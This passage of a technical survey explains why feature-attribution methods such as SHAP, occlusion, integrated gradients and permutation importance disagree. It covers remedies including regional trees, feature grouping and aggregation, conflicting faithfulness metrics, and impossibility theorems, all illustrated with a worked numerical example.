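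| Treatment of interactions | Reference: all cases | Reference: cases with x3 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure effects, as in partial dependence | (1.5, 1, 1.25) | (1.5, 2, 0) |
| Partial effects, as in SHAP | (1.5, 1.5, 1.75) | (1.5, 2, 0) |
| Full effects, as in permutation importance | (1.5, 2, 2.25) | (1.5, 2, 0) |

The restriction also changes the reference point for the scores, from the average output of all cases (middle column) to the average among cases with x3 = 1 (last column), which is 4. Feature x3 now gets a score of 0 because every case in the comparison has the same value for it. A reader has to learn its effect by comparing the regions' average outputs, which are 4 and 1.5. The gradient stays at (3, 1, 4.5) because it doesn't use a reference distribution.

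Real models seldom come with a formula that shows where to divide the data. Laberge and colleagues find the regions with a decision tree, which they call an FD-Tree:

1. Draw 600 data points.
2. For every pair of points and every feature, copy that feature's value from one point to the other and record the change in the model's output.
3. Try splitting the data at different values of each feature that interacts strongly, and use the recorded changes to calculate how much interaction remains in the two parts.
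4. Keep the best split, then repeat the search within each part until the tree reaches a chosen depth.

The second step takes the most computation. With 600 points, it needs about 360,000 model runs per feature, although the search can then reuse the results at every split.

The experiments used 60 random forests and boosted-tree models trained on six datasets, with nine FD-Trees per model, combining depths of one to three with three measures of interaction. They also had to rule out a trivial explanation for any success, since even random splits reduced disagreement. A smaller region usually contains more similar outputs, so all the scores shrink, and the squared differences between methods shrink with them.

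A stricter control used ordinary regression trees fitted to the model's output. These trees directly minimise the spread of outputs within each region and produced the smallest scores of all, but the FD-Trees reduced disagreement more. This is good evidence that interactions affect disagreement beyond the effect of score size. In 5 of 12 comparisons, none of the three ways of measuring interaction was significantly better than the others. In the other 7, the best was the squared difference between partial dependence and permutation importance.

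For a model of hourly bicycle rentals, permutation importance over the whole dataset ranked the working-day feature second, SHAP ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. Every FD-Tree for these data split first on this feature. Within the resulting regions, the hour's effect on predictions peaks at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, a pattern that a single score for each feature obscures. On the census income data, all the trees for random forests split first on marriage. Being older lowered the predicted chance of a high income for married people but raised it for unmarried people.

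A user has to understand the regions and then read a separate explanation for each. Scores can also jump at a boundary even if the model's output changes smoothly there, so two people with nearly identical data can get different explanations. Laberge and colleagues accept the extra reading to get a faithful account.

### Dependent features and smooth effects

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger and colleagues extend the regional trees so that they can also reduce disagreement caused by correlated features. The user chooses two treatments to reconcile, such as pure and full effects or marginal and conditional ones, and the method searches for the splits that bring their results closest together. It tries up to 40 thresholds per feature, keeps at least 20 cases in each region, and undoes splits that reduce the difference too little.

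The remaining disagreement on the bicycle data was measured for boosted trees, a random forest and a neural network, and the ranges cover all three models. The regions came from the training data and the measurements from the test data.

| Source of disagreement | Explanation of | 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure or full effects | single predictions | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
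| Pure or full effects | overall performance | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| Marginal or conditional treatment | single predictions | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Marginal or conditional treatment | overall performance | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

These are large reductions, but they come from a single dataset and include any reduction that other splits would also produce by shrinking the scores. If the percentages refer to squared differences, they also make the improvement look larger than it is in the scores themselves. When 4% of the squared difference remains, the typical difference is still a fifth of its original size.

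The bicycle data suit regional methods because a day either is or isn't a working day. Herbinger et al. note that smoothly varying effects need more regions. If x3 in the worked example were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, independently of x2, no split would remove the product entirely. Splitting x3 into two equal bands would leave 25% of the squared disagreement between pure and full effects, four bands 6%, and eight bands 1.6%. Each doubling of the number of bands would only halve the typical difference.

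Correlation also declines slowly as the data is split. In the lender example, where applicants' income and house value have a correlation of 0.8, splitting the data at the average house value lowers the correlation within each half only to 0.63.

Leaving some interactions in place can limit the number of regions. When *GRANITE* ignored interactions between two features and targeted only larger ones, it split the bicycle data once, on working days. Each region still had an interaction between hour and temperature, which a plot can show. The user gets fewer regions but has to read a two-feature plot instead of a list of scores.

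### Scoring groups of features

Another option is to give one score to features that act together. If x2 and x3 form a group in the worked example, the model is a sum of one part that depends on x1 and another that depends on the group. Occlusion removes the whole group, and Shapley values treat it as a single player. The group's integrated-gradients score is the sum of its members' scores, 2 and 2.5. All three methods give 3 to x1 and 4.5 to the group, for a total of 7.5.

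A user can find such a group by comparing each feature's effect when it is the only one present with its effect when it is added last. The two effects are 3 and 3 for x1, 0 and 4 for x2, and 0.5 and 4.5 for x3. The gap of 4 for both x2 and x3 suggests that these two features interact.

Laberge and Ahmad apply adaptive grouping to tabular data and to patches of pixels. Their method, AGREED, looks for groups that interact little with each other. They prove that if no interaction between groups remains, a single explanation is best by every faithfulness measure they consider. Fixed patches offer no such guarantee, because a grid may cut through a shape that the network detects only as a whole. This is another possible reason for the contrast Krishna and colleagues found between patches and single pixels.

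Grouping features loses detail. A score of 4.5 for the group doesn't show whether x2 or x3 matters more, and Laberge and Ahmad ask how a group's contribution should be interpreted. Putting every feature in a single group always produces perfect agreement, but in the worked example that group's score is 7.5, which only repeats the prediction.

### Cutting a text into segments

Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, adapted the idea of regions to text summaries by changing the input itself. They divided news articles into segments of related sentences and applied the explanation methods to each segment separately. They used two language models that write summaries, BART for the XSum collection and PEGASUS for CNN/Daily Mail, with 500 articles from each collection.

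The procedure converts each sentence to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar sentences into segments with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It merges any segment with fewer than two sentences into another. LIME, DeepLIFT, attention and a gradient-based version of SHAP score the words, and the procedure combines these scores into a score for each sentence. It then averages the agreement between the methods over the segments.

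The measures of agreement moved in different directions:

| Data and pair of methods | Measure | Whole article | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail, attention and gradient-based SHAP | feature agreement, k = 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DeepLIFT and gradient-based SHAP | feature agreement, k = 4 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| XSum, attention and LIME | rank agreement, k = 4 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| XSum, attention and DeepLIFT | pairwise rank agreement | 0.75 | 0.68 |
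| XSum, attention and DeepLIFT | rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.43 |

The gains are all on top-k measures, where the agreement expected by chance rises when there are fewer sentences to rank. If an article of 24 sentences is split into four segments of six, two random rankings share on average 17% of their top four sentences across the whole article, but 67% within a segment. In a segment of four sentences, they always share all four. The two measures whose chance levels don't depend on length show no gain for attention and DeepLIFT, and Aswani and Shetty report that segmentation did not improve these measures on either dataset. They call their hypothesis partially supported, but the abstract of the 2025 revision, *Let's Agree to Disagree*, describes a substantial decrease in disagreement.

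A deeper problem with comparing the two columns is that the segment explanations concern the summaries the model writes for the segments, which may differ from its summary of the whole article. If an article names a minister in one segment and reports "her" resignation in another, the model can connect the two only when it sees both. Segmentation replaces the input, the prediction and the comparison, whereas a regional tree changes only the comparison. So even a real rise in agreement after segmentation would not resolve a disagreement between explanations of the original summary.

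### Combining explanations into one

A user who can't change the model or the question can still merge the explanations. The simplest way is to average the scores or the ranks. AGREE, a 2023 framework, gives some explanations more weight than others. According to Aswani and Shetty, the weights are confidence scores based on "neighborhood alignment", which is higher when a method gives similar explanations for similar inputs. They add that its creators found that it improved fidelity.

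This kind of robustness helps against random error. If LIME's scores vary widely between nearly identical patients, giving those scores less weight makes the result steadier. But stability isn't evidence that a method measures the right quantity, since a procedure that returned (1, 1, 1) for every model and input would be perfectly stable.

When the methods have different targets, the weights can determine the combined ranking. In the worked example, Shapley values rank x1 first and occlusion ranks it last. A weighted average of their ranks puts x1 first if Shapley values have three times the weight of occlusion, and last if the weights are reversed. Adding near-duplicate methods has the same effect as changing the weights. For example, a user who combines Shapley values, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and occlusion with equal weights gives the Shapley ranking three quarters of the total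 weight.

The main objection to combining explanations is that an average of different quantities may not measure anything meaningful. In the example of the two investments, averaging the first one's gradient of 1.05 with its contribution of $105,000 gives about 52,500, which is neither a rate nor an amount. Averaging the ranks avoids mixing units but produces a tie, because each investment ranks first once and second once. The tie hides the fact that the second investment is clearly the better place for another dollar, while the first clearly contributes more to the total.

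The objection doesn't hold for every average. Occlusion and Shapley values are both amounts, and their average in the worked example is (3, 3, 3.5). These are exactly LIME's scores when each feature stays on with probability 0.75, so each score is what a feature adds, on average, when every other feature is present three times out of four. The average therefore has a definite meaning, though a user is unlikely to have asked for it. Its score of 3 for x2 is neither the effect of removing x2, which is 4, nor x2's share when the product is divided equally, which is 2.

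Another way to combine explanations is to report only the features that two methods both place in their top k with the same sign. Laberge and colleagues mention this approach alongside rank averaging, and object that both leave the root cause of the disagreement uninvestigated. With k = 2, occlusion selects x3 and x2, while Shapley values select x1 and x3. The merged list contains only x3, so a reader would not know that Shapley values put x1 first.

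Showing the explanations side by side preserves such information. Laberge and colleagues recommend this for explaining a model over the whole dataset, because gaps between partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance reveal possible interactions. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) notes that other researchers treat disagreement as useful diversity, or as a sign that a classifier lacks robustness and needs an audit. It also lists the drawbacks of showing the disagreement, which user studies have found confuses people and lowers their trust in a system.

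### Removing, avoiding or hiding a cause

The remedies can be compared by what each does to the product x2·x3, which makes occlusion and Shapley values disagree in the worked example.

| Remedy | What happens to the product | Effect on the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Training with PEAR | It can shrink, at some cost in accuracy | Partly removes it |
| Selecting an equally accurate model | The chosen model may not contain it | Removes it if such a model exists |
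| Dropping x3 before training | The model can't contain it | Removes it |
| Fixing x3 within a region | It stays in the model, but x3 doesn't vary in the comparison | Avoids it |
| Grouping x2 with x3 | It stays in the model and belongs to one group | Avoids it |
| Averaging the scores or ranks | It stays in the model and in the scores | Hides it |

A simple way to tell these effects apart is to rerun occlusion and Shapley values on the current model, one feature at a time, with the original baseline. After averaging, regional explanation or grouping, occlusion still gives x2 a score of 4 and Shapley values still give it 2. The two methods agree only if the model no longer contains the product.

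Avoiding a cause of disagreement is still better than hiding it, because the user can see what has changed. A score described as "compared with other people for whom x3 is 1" or "the joint contribution of x2 and x3" comes with a complete statement of the question it answers. An averaged score has no such description, so someone who receives 3 for x2 can't recover the 4 and the 2 that were averaged, or learn that they differ because of an interaction.

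The gradient measures a rate and occlusion measures an amount, so removing the product doesn't reconcile them. They rank different features first even for the linear formula 3·x1 + x2 + 0.5. Regional trees and feature groups don't address this conflict either, and averaging the two methods' scores produces numbers without a unit. The user has to decide whether the task requires a rate or an amount.

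The available remedies also depend on timing. A developer who is still building a lender's model can train it so that explanation methods agree, or choose a simpler model. Once the lender has refused an applicant, retraining produces explanations of a different model from the one used in her case. The lender can still compare her with a region, such as other self-employed applicants, but it then has to tell her which comparison it made. That comparison can't show whether being self-employed counted against her, because everyone in the region is self-employed and the feature's score is therefore zero.

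## Whether agreement shows that an explanation is right

A baseline, like a region, can hide a feature's effect. It can do this for several methods at once, so that they all assign the feature zero, and their agreement is then very little evidence about the model.

### A baseline on which three methods agree

Suppose the baseline in the worked example changes from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 2, 1). The output at the new baseline is 2.5, so the methods now explain a difference of 5. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 adds 3, and raising x2 from 2 to 4 while x3 stays at 1 adds 2. Shapley values, integrated gradients and occlusion all give (3, 2, 0), and all six of Krishna and colleagues' agreement measures equal 1.

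But raising x3 from 1 to 2 increases the output from 7.5 to 12, and lowering it to 0 reduces the output to 3. The output changes by 4.5 per unit of x3, compared with 3 for x1 and 1 for x2.

The three methods are right to give x3 a zero, because x3 accounts for none of the difference in output between this input and this baseline. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't use x3. The formula 3·x1 + x2 + 0.5 doesn't use x3, and it has the same output as the original at the input, at the baseline and at every mixture of the two. All three methods therefore give it (3, 2, 0) as well. If x3 marks membership of a protected group, an auditor needs to know which formula the lender uses, and the methods' agreement doesn't help to determine that.

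More methods with the same baseline wouldn't help either, because they would also run the model only with x3 at 1. The gradient is (3, 1, 4.5) for the original formula and (3, 1, 0) for the other, so it separates them. A second baseline with x3 at 0 also separates them. Schlegel and Hänsch describe the same problem in images, where an important region can score low because it happens to match the baseline.

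### Tests of faithfulness

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) points out that nobody knows the true reasons for a real model's prediction, so researchers usually can't compare an explanation with them. Most tests instead check for something that should be true if the explanation is faithful.

Deletion tests check that the top-ranked features matter to the output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out two common versions:

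- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with the top k features deleted)
- sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only the top k features kept)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the prediction needs its top features, and low sufficiency, because those features are enough to support the prediction. Both tests normally use the probability of the predicted class, but they work the same way on the output of the worked example. With the zero baseline, they compare occlusion and Shapley values as follows:

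| Explanation | Top features | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, k = 1 | x3 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Shapley values, k = 1 | x1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Occlusion, k = 2 | x3, x2 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Shapley values, k = 2 | x1, x3 | 7.5 | 4 |

At k = 1, occlusion scores better on comprehensiveness and Shapley values score better on sufficiency. At k = 2, both results reverse, even though neither explanation has changed and the model has no randomness.

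A deletion test also assumes that its replacement values represent absence. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that the choice of baseline significantly affects the result. If the test uses (0, 2, 1), the explanation (3, 2, 0) passes perfectly, because deleting x3 changes nothing and keeping only x1 and x2 preserves the whole output. The test then can't detect what the explanation misses. Like occlusion, deletion can also run the model on inputs unlike any in its training data.

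Infidelity, another measure that Shanklin and colleagues discuss, uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It perturbs the input, uses the scores to predict the change in output, and averages the squared error. Because infidelity multiplies scores by changes in the features, the scores in the worked example must first be converted from amounts to rates. If the test then sets one feature at a time to zero, occlusion has an error of 0 and Shapley values have an average error of 2.67. If it sets all three to zero together, Shapley values have an error of 0 and occlusion has an error of 16. Faithfulness correlation, which *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) describes, checks only that scores and output changes rise and fall together, so doubling every score would leave it unchanged.

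The test known as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", avoids the strange inputs by retraining. Researchers delete the top-ranked features from the training and test data, train a new model and measure how much accuracy falls. The test assumes that accuracy will fall sharply if the original model relied on the deleted features, but it may not if the remaining features carry much of the same information. The lender's formula, 3·x1, uses only income (x1), which has a correlation of 0.8 with house value. A model trained without income can use house value instead and still explain 64% of the variation in the scores. If the data included a perfect substitute for income, accuracy wouldn't fall at all.

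Researchers who build a model themselves know which features it uses and can check explanations against them. *AttributionLab* (2023) does this with designed data and a designed network, then scores each attribution by precision, recall and F1, which combines the two. Precision is roughly the share of the attribution that falls on features the network uses, and recall is the share of those features that the attribution covers. The paper also checks its findings on a trained image network, since a method that works on a designed network may fail on a trained one.

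Knowing a model's formula doesn't always determine the correct scores. In the worked example, the formula doesn't determine how to divide credit for the product x2·x3 between the two features. Designed models are most convincing on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a method gives credit to a feature that the model never uses. Even then, conditional Shapley values would fail the test by design, as the example of the lender who ignores house value shows. They measure what a feature reveals about the output, even if the model never uses that feature.

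### Disagreement among the tests

Barr and colleagues, all of them at the bank Capital One, asked in 2023 if such tests at least select the same explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), a workshop paper, they trained logistic regressions and three-layer neural networks on one synthetic and four public datasets. They explained the predictions with DeepSHAP, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, each with four baselines, and added random scores as a control. That makes 13 sets of explanations for each neural network, which they ranked by three measures:

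- PGI adds small random changes to the top k features and measures how far the prediction moves.
- ABC perturbs the features in order of importance and takes the area under the curve of the model's performance.
- BND, the bottleneck distance, compares the overall shape of a set of explanations with the shapes of the other sets, and prefers the set closest to the rest.

They first tested the measures on a case where the correct result was known. Starting from the correct explanations of a logistic regression, they shuffled a growing share of them between data points, making the explanations steadily less faithful. Only ABC's score worsened steadily. BND's score barely changed until more than half the explanations were assigned to the wrong data points, and PGI's score sometimes improved.

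Barr and colleagues conclude that there is "little consensus" among the measures. They show the correlations only as heatmaps, but they also list the three combinations of method and baseline that score best on each measure, which gives a more specific result.

| Dataset | Data points | Top three shared by ABC and PGI | Top three shared by BND and the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1,000 | 3 | 0 |
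| German Credit | 1,000 | 3 | 2 |
| Adult Census | 48,842 | 3 | 1 |
| Spam emails | 4,601 | 3 | 1 |
| Human activity | 10,299 | 3 | 0 |

ABC and PGI chose the same three combinations in the same order on every dataset, so most of their disagreement must be further down the rankings. BND shared 4 of its 15 choices with them, close to the average of 3.5 expected from random picks among 13 candidates.

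Unlike the other two measures, BND never runs the model on a perturbed input. It favors explanations that resemble others, so it treats agreement as a sign of quality. Barr and his co-authors warn that if most candidates are poor, BND will probably choose a poor one. BND's overlap with the other two measures is near chance, which is some evidence against inferring faithfulness from agreement, though three measures on five datasets are too few to settle the question.

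The agreement between ABC and PGI is also fragile. On the spam data, the baseline that PGI ranked highest for integrated gradients changed at k = 12 features and again after k = 41. With one type of random change, PGI ranked random scores above integrated gradients with a baseline of median values.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) also reports that faithfulness measures rank explanation methods differently, and that measures with similar mechanisms give similar rankings. That fits the match between ABC and PGI, which both perturb important features. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) finds the same problem in explanations that language models write. Two yes-or-no tests of faithfulness gave opposite verdicts on 48% of explanations for a set of commonsense questions, close to the 50% expected from two coin flips. The rate ranged from 36% for one model to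 54% for another. Written explanations aren't feature attributions, so this result extends the finding to another kind of explanation rather than replicating it.

One response is to look for the best measure. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes judging a measure by its diagnosticity, which is the probability that it gives the more faithful of two explanations the better score. Since the true order is unknown for a real model, the study used random explanations as the less faithful ones. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scored highest. This test helps to rule out measures that can't separate serious explanations from random ones, but it doesn't show how to choose between two serious explanations, which is where comprehensiveness and sufficiency conflict in the worked example.

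Shanklin and colleagues think that the conflicts come mostly from an incomplete definition. The phrase "accurately represents the model's behaviour" doesn't specify which changed inputs to compare, what counts as a good result on each, or how to combine the results into one number. They show that many existing measures differ only in these three choices, and they distinguish such differences in what is being measured from errors in measuring a fixed quantity. Their example is the notice that an American lender must send when it refuses credit, which must state the principal reasons for the refusal. They examine one bank's proposed procedure, which ranks lists of reasons by their average Shapley contribution, and find that the rules and purposes of the notice justify some of the procedure's choices and leave others open.

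Laberge and Ahmad attribute conflicts between measures to the same interactions that make explanation methods conflict. With the baseline (0, 2, 1), the worked example has no interactions left, and (3, 2, 0) is the best explanation by every measure they consider. So all the methods and measures that use the same baseline can agree on an explanation that is useless to the auditor who asks about x3.

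### The impossibility theorems

The shared baseline misleads because x3 happens to have the same value in the baseline and the input. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that attributions can fail even without such a coincidence. Its theorems concern how a model behaves when a feature moves within a small window around its current value. An applicant may need to know this to see what she could change to get a better decision, and a developer may need it to check whether a model responds to an irrelevant feature.

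The theorems have conditions on the method, the baseline and the models:

- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output over the baseline.
- The method is linear. For a model that is a sum of single-feature functions, this means that each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The baseline distribution includes values of the feature outside the window.
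- The class of possible models is moderately rich, so that what a model does inside the window doesn't fix what it does outside. Neural networks easily satisfy this condition.

Integrated gradients and SHAP with marginal treatment are complete and linear. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME are not complete, so the theorems don't cover them.

Now suppose that someone uses the scores to answer a yes-or-no question about the window, such as "does the output rise with this feature?" Let sensitivity be the probability of answering "yes" for the model on which a true "yes" is least likely, and let specificity be the probability of answering "no" for the model on which a true "no" is least likely. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, whatever rule the person uses to read the scores,

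sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Someone who ignores the scores and answers "yes" with probability q has a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q, which add up to 1, so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing.

The idea of the proof is to build models that behave differently inside the window but have identical scores. For a sum of single-feature functions, completeness and linearity force the score of feature j to be

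fⱼ(xⱼ) − the average of fⱼ over the baseline.

This depends on the function's value at xⱼ, a single point in the window, and on its values across the baseline, but not directly on the slope inside the window. The table gives points for three one-feature models, each made of straight lines between those points. The input is 1, the window runs from 0.9 to 1.1, and the baseline is 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Score |
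|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Flat | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Falling | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Shapley values, integrated gradients and occlusion all give each of the three models a score of 3, so the methods agree perfectly. An applicant who reads the 3 as advice to raise the feature will gain under the rising model, lose under the falling one and see no change under the flat one. If the falling model instead gave 5 at the input, setting its output at the baseline to 2 would bring the score back to 3. The proof makes such adjustments outside the window, so it needs the baseline values to lie there.

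Each 3 correctly describes the rise from baseline to input, so the theorems don't show that the scores are wrong. The problem also doesn't arise for every model. If a user knows that a model is linear, a positive score for a feature above its baseline shows that the output rises with that feature. The inequality describes the worst case over a class of models, but the paper also gives an average-case result, so the problem isn't confined to contrived examples.

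Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both properties in the paper's theorem, completeness and linearity, and the theorem would still apply if all methods with these properties always agreed. The theorem therefore differs from Sarpong and Commey's summary of the paper, which is that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties, making disagreement unavoidable.

The gradient distinguishes the three models, with slopes of 10, 0 and −10, but it also has a limit. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it rules out enough functions to lower the Rademacher complexity of the set that the user still considers possible after seeing the prediction. Rademacher complexity measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative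 if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, and SHAP is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree.

Both become informative about simpler models, such as shallow trees or smooth functions with low gradients and curvature. For example, if the slope at the input is 10 and changes by at most 5 per unit, it stays between 9.5 and 10.5 within 0.1 of the input. Without a limit on curvature, the slope could change sign right next to the input. Günther and colleagues add that a developer could vouch that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood.

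They call current local explanations "meaningless" without assurances of this kind, which goes too far. A gradient of 4.5 for x3 gives the exact rate of change at that input and rules out the formula 3·x1 + x2 + 0.5, whose rate of change in x3 is 0. Under their definition, this isn't information, because ruling out some functions may leave a set that is just as complex.

### Naming the question and querying the model

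Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the task first, then evaluating the model repeatedly on inputs relevant to it. They argue that this can outperform more complicated attribution methods.

Two runs of the model are enough to show how the output would change for an applicant who could raise her feature from 1 to 1.1. The output goes from 3 to 4 in the rising model, goes from 3 to 2 in the falling model, and stays at 3 in the flat model. The auditor in the worked example can set x3 to 0 and see the output drop from 7.5 to 3. Neither check requires choosing how to divide an interaction.

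Broader questions, such as whether a feature has any effect anywhere in a window, take more runs of the model. A user can sample points at random, but a narrow spike may fall between them. If the spike covers 1% of the window, a sample of 300 random points will miss it about 5% of the time. Each point takes another run, so a thorough check is practical for a small tabular model but slow for a large network.

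Direct queries also require a developer to know what to ask. A model with 200 features has 19,900 pairs that might interact, and a developer looking for unexpected faults has no particular pair in mind. Attributions are still useful in that case because they can suggest possible faults, which the developer can then confirm or reject with direct queries.

### Agreement and disagreement as evidence

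Agreement between methods is evidence that an explanation is right when the methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose a question has a definite answer, such as which of ten features would lower the output most if removed, and two methods each name the right feature 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other nine features, both name the right one in 64% of cases and the same wrong one in 0.4%, so when they agree, they are right about 99% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree in every case but are still right only 80% of the time, so the second method adds no evidence.

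Real methods lie somewhere between these extremes, and you can't tell where from their names. Shapley values, integrated gradients and occlusion can all miss the same feature if they share a baseline, so their agreement doesn't amount to three independent pieces of evidence. Training a model with PEAR raises agreement by design, so agreement on that model is weaker evidence that the explanations are right.

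The gradient and occlusion are a better pair for checking whether a model uses a feature at all, because they fail in different cases. The gradient is zero where the output has levelled off, even if the feature caused the earlier rise. Occlusion gives zero where the feature matches its baseline or where two effects cancel. If both give zero, with occlusion tested against several baselines, there are fewer ways the feature could still matter. Their rankings aren't comparable, but a zero from either method means that no effect was found.

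Disagreement between methods can be measured without knowing the correct explanation, so it can serve as a warning when none is available. Schlegel and Hänsch, drawing on Krishna and colleagues, treat strong disagreement as a reason not to trust a single explanation without further checks, and note that methods in high agreement can still all be wrong. The warning is most useful when the methods share a unit and a baseline and have little estimation error, because the disagreement then reflects something in the model. With the zero baseline, for example, occlusion gives x2 a score of 4 and Shapley values give it 2. A user who sees this gap can set x3 to 0 and then change x2 from 4 to 0. The output stays at 3, which shows that x2 matters only in combination with x3.

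Disagreement between methods that differ in unit or baseline is often a false alarm, as when the gradient and occlusion disagree about a linear formula. Agreement on a wrong explanation is harder to notice, because a user who sees three matching lists has no obvious reason to run another check. In the shared-baseline example, trying a second baseline would have exposed the problem. With x3 set to 0 in the baseline, the same three methods disagree, and each gives x3 a score of at least 2.5.
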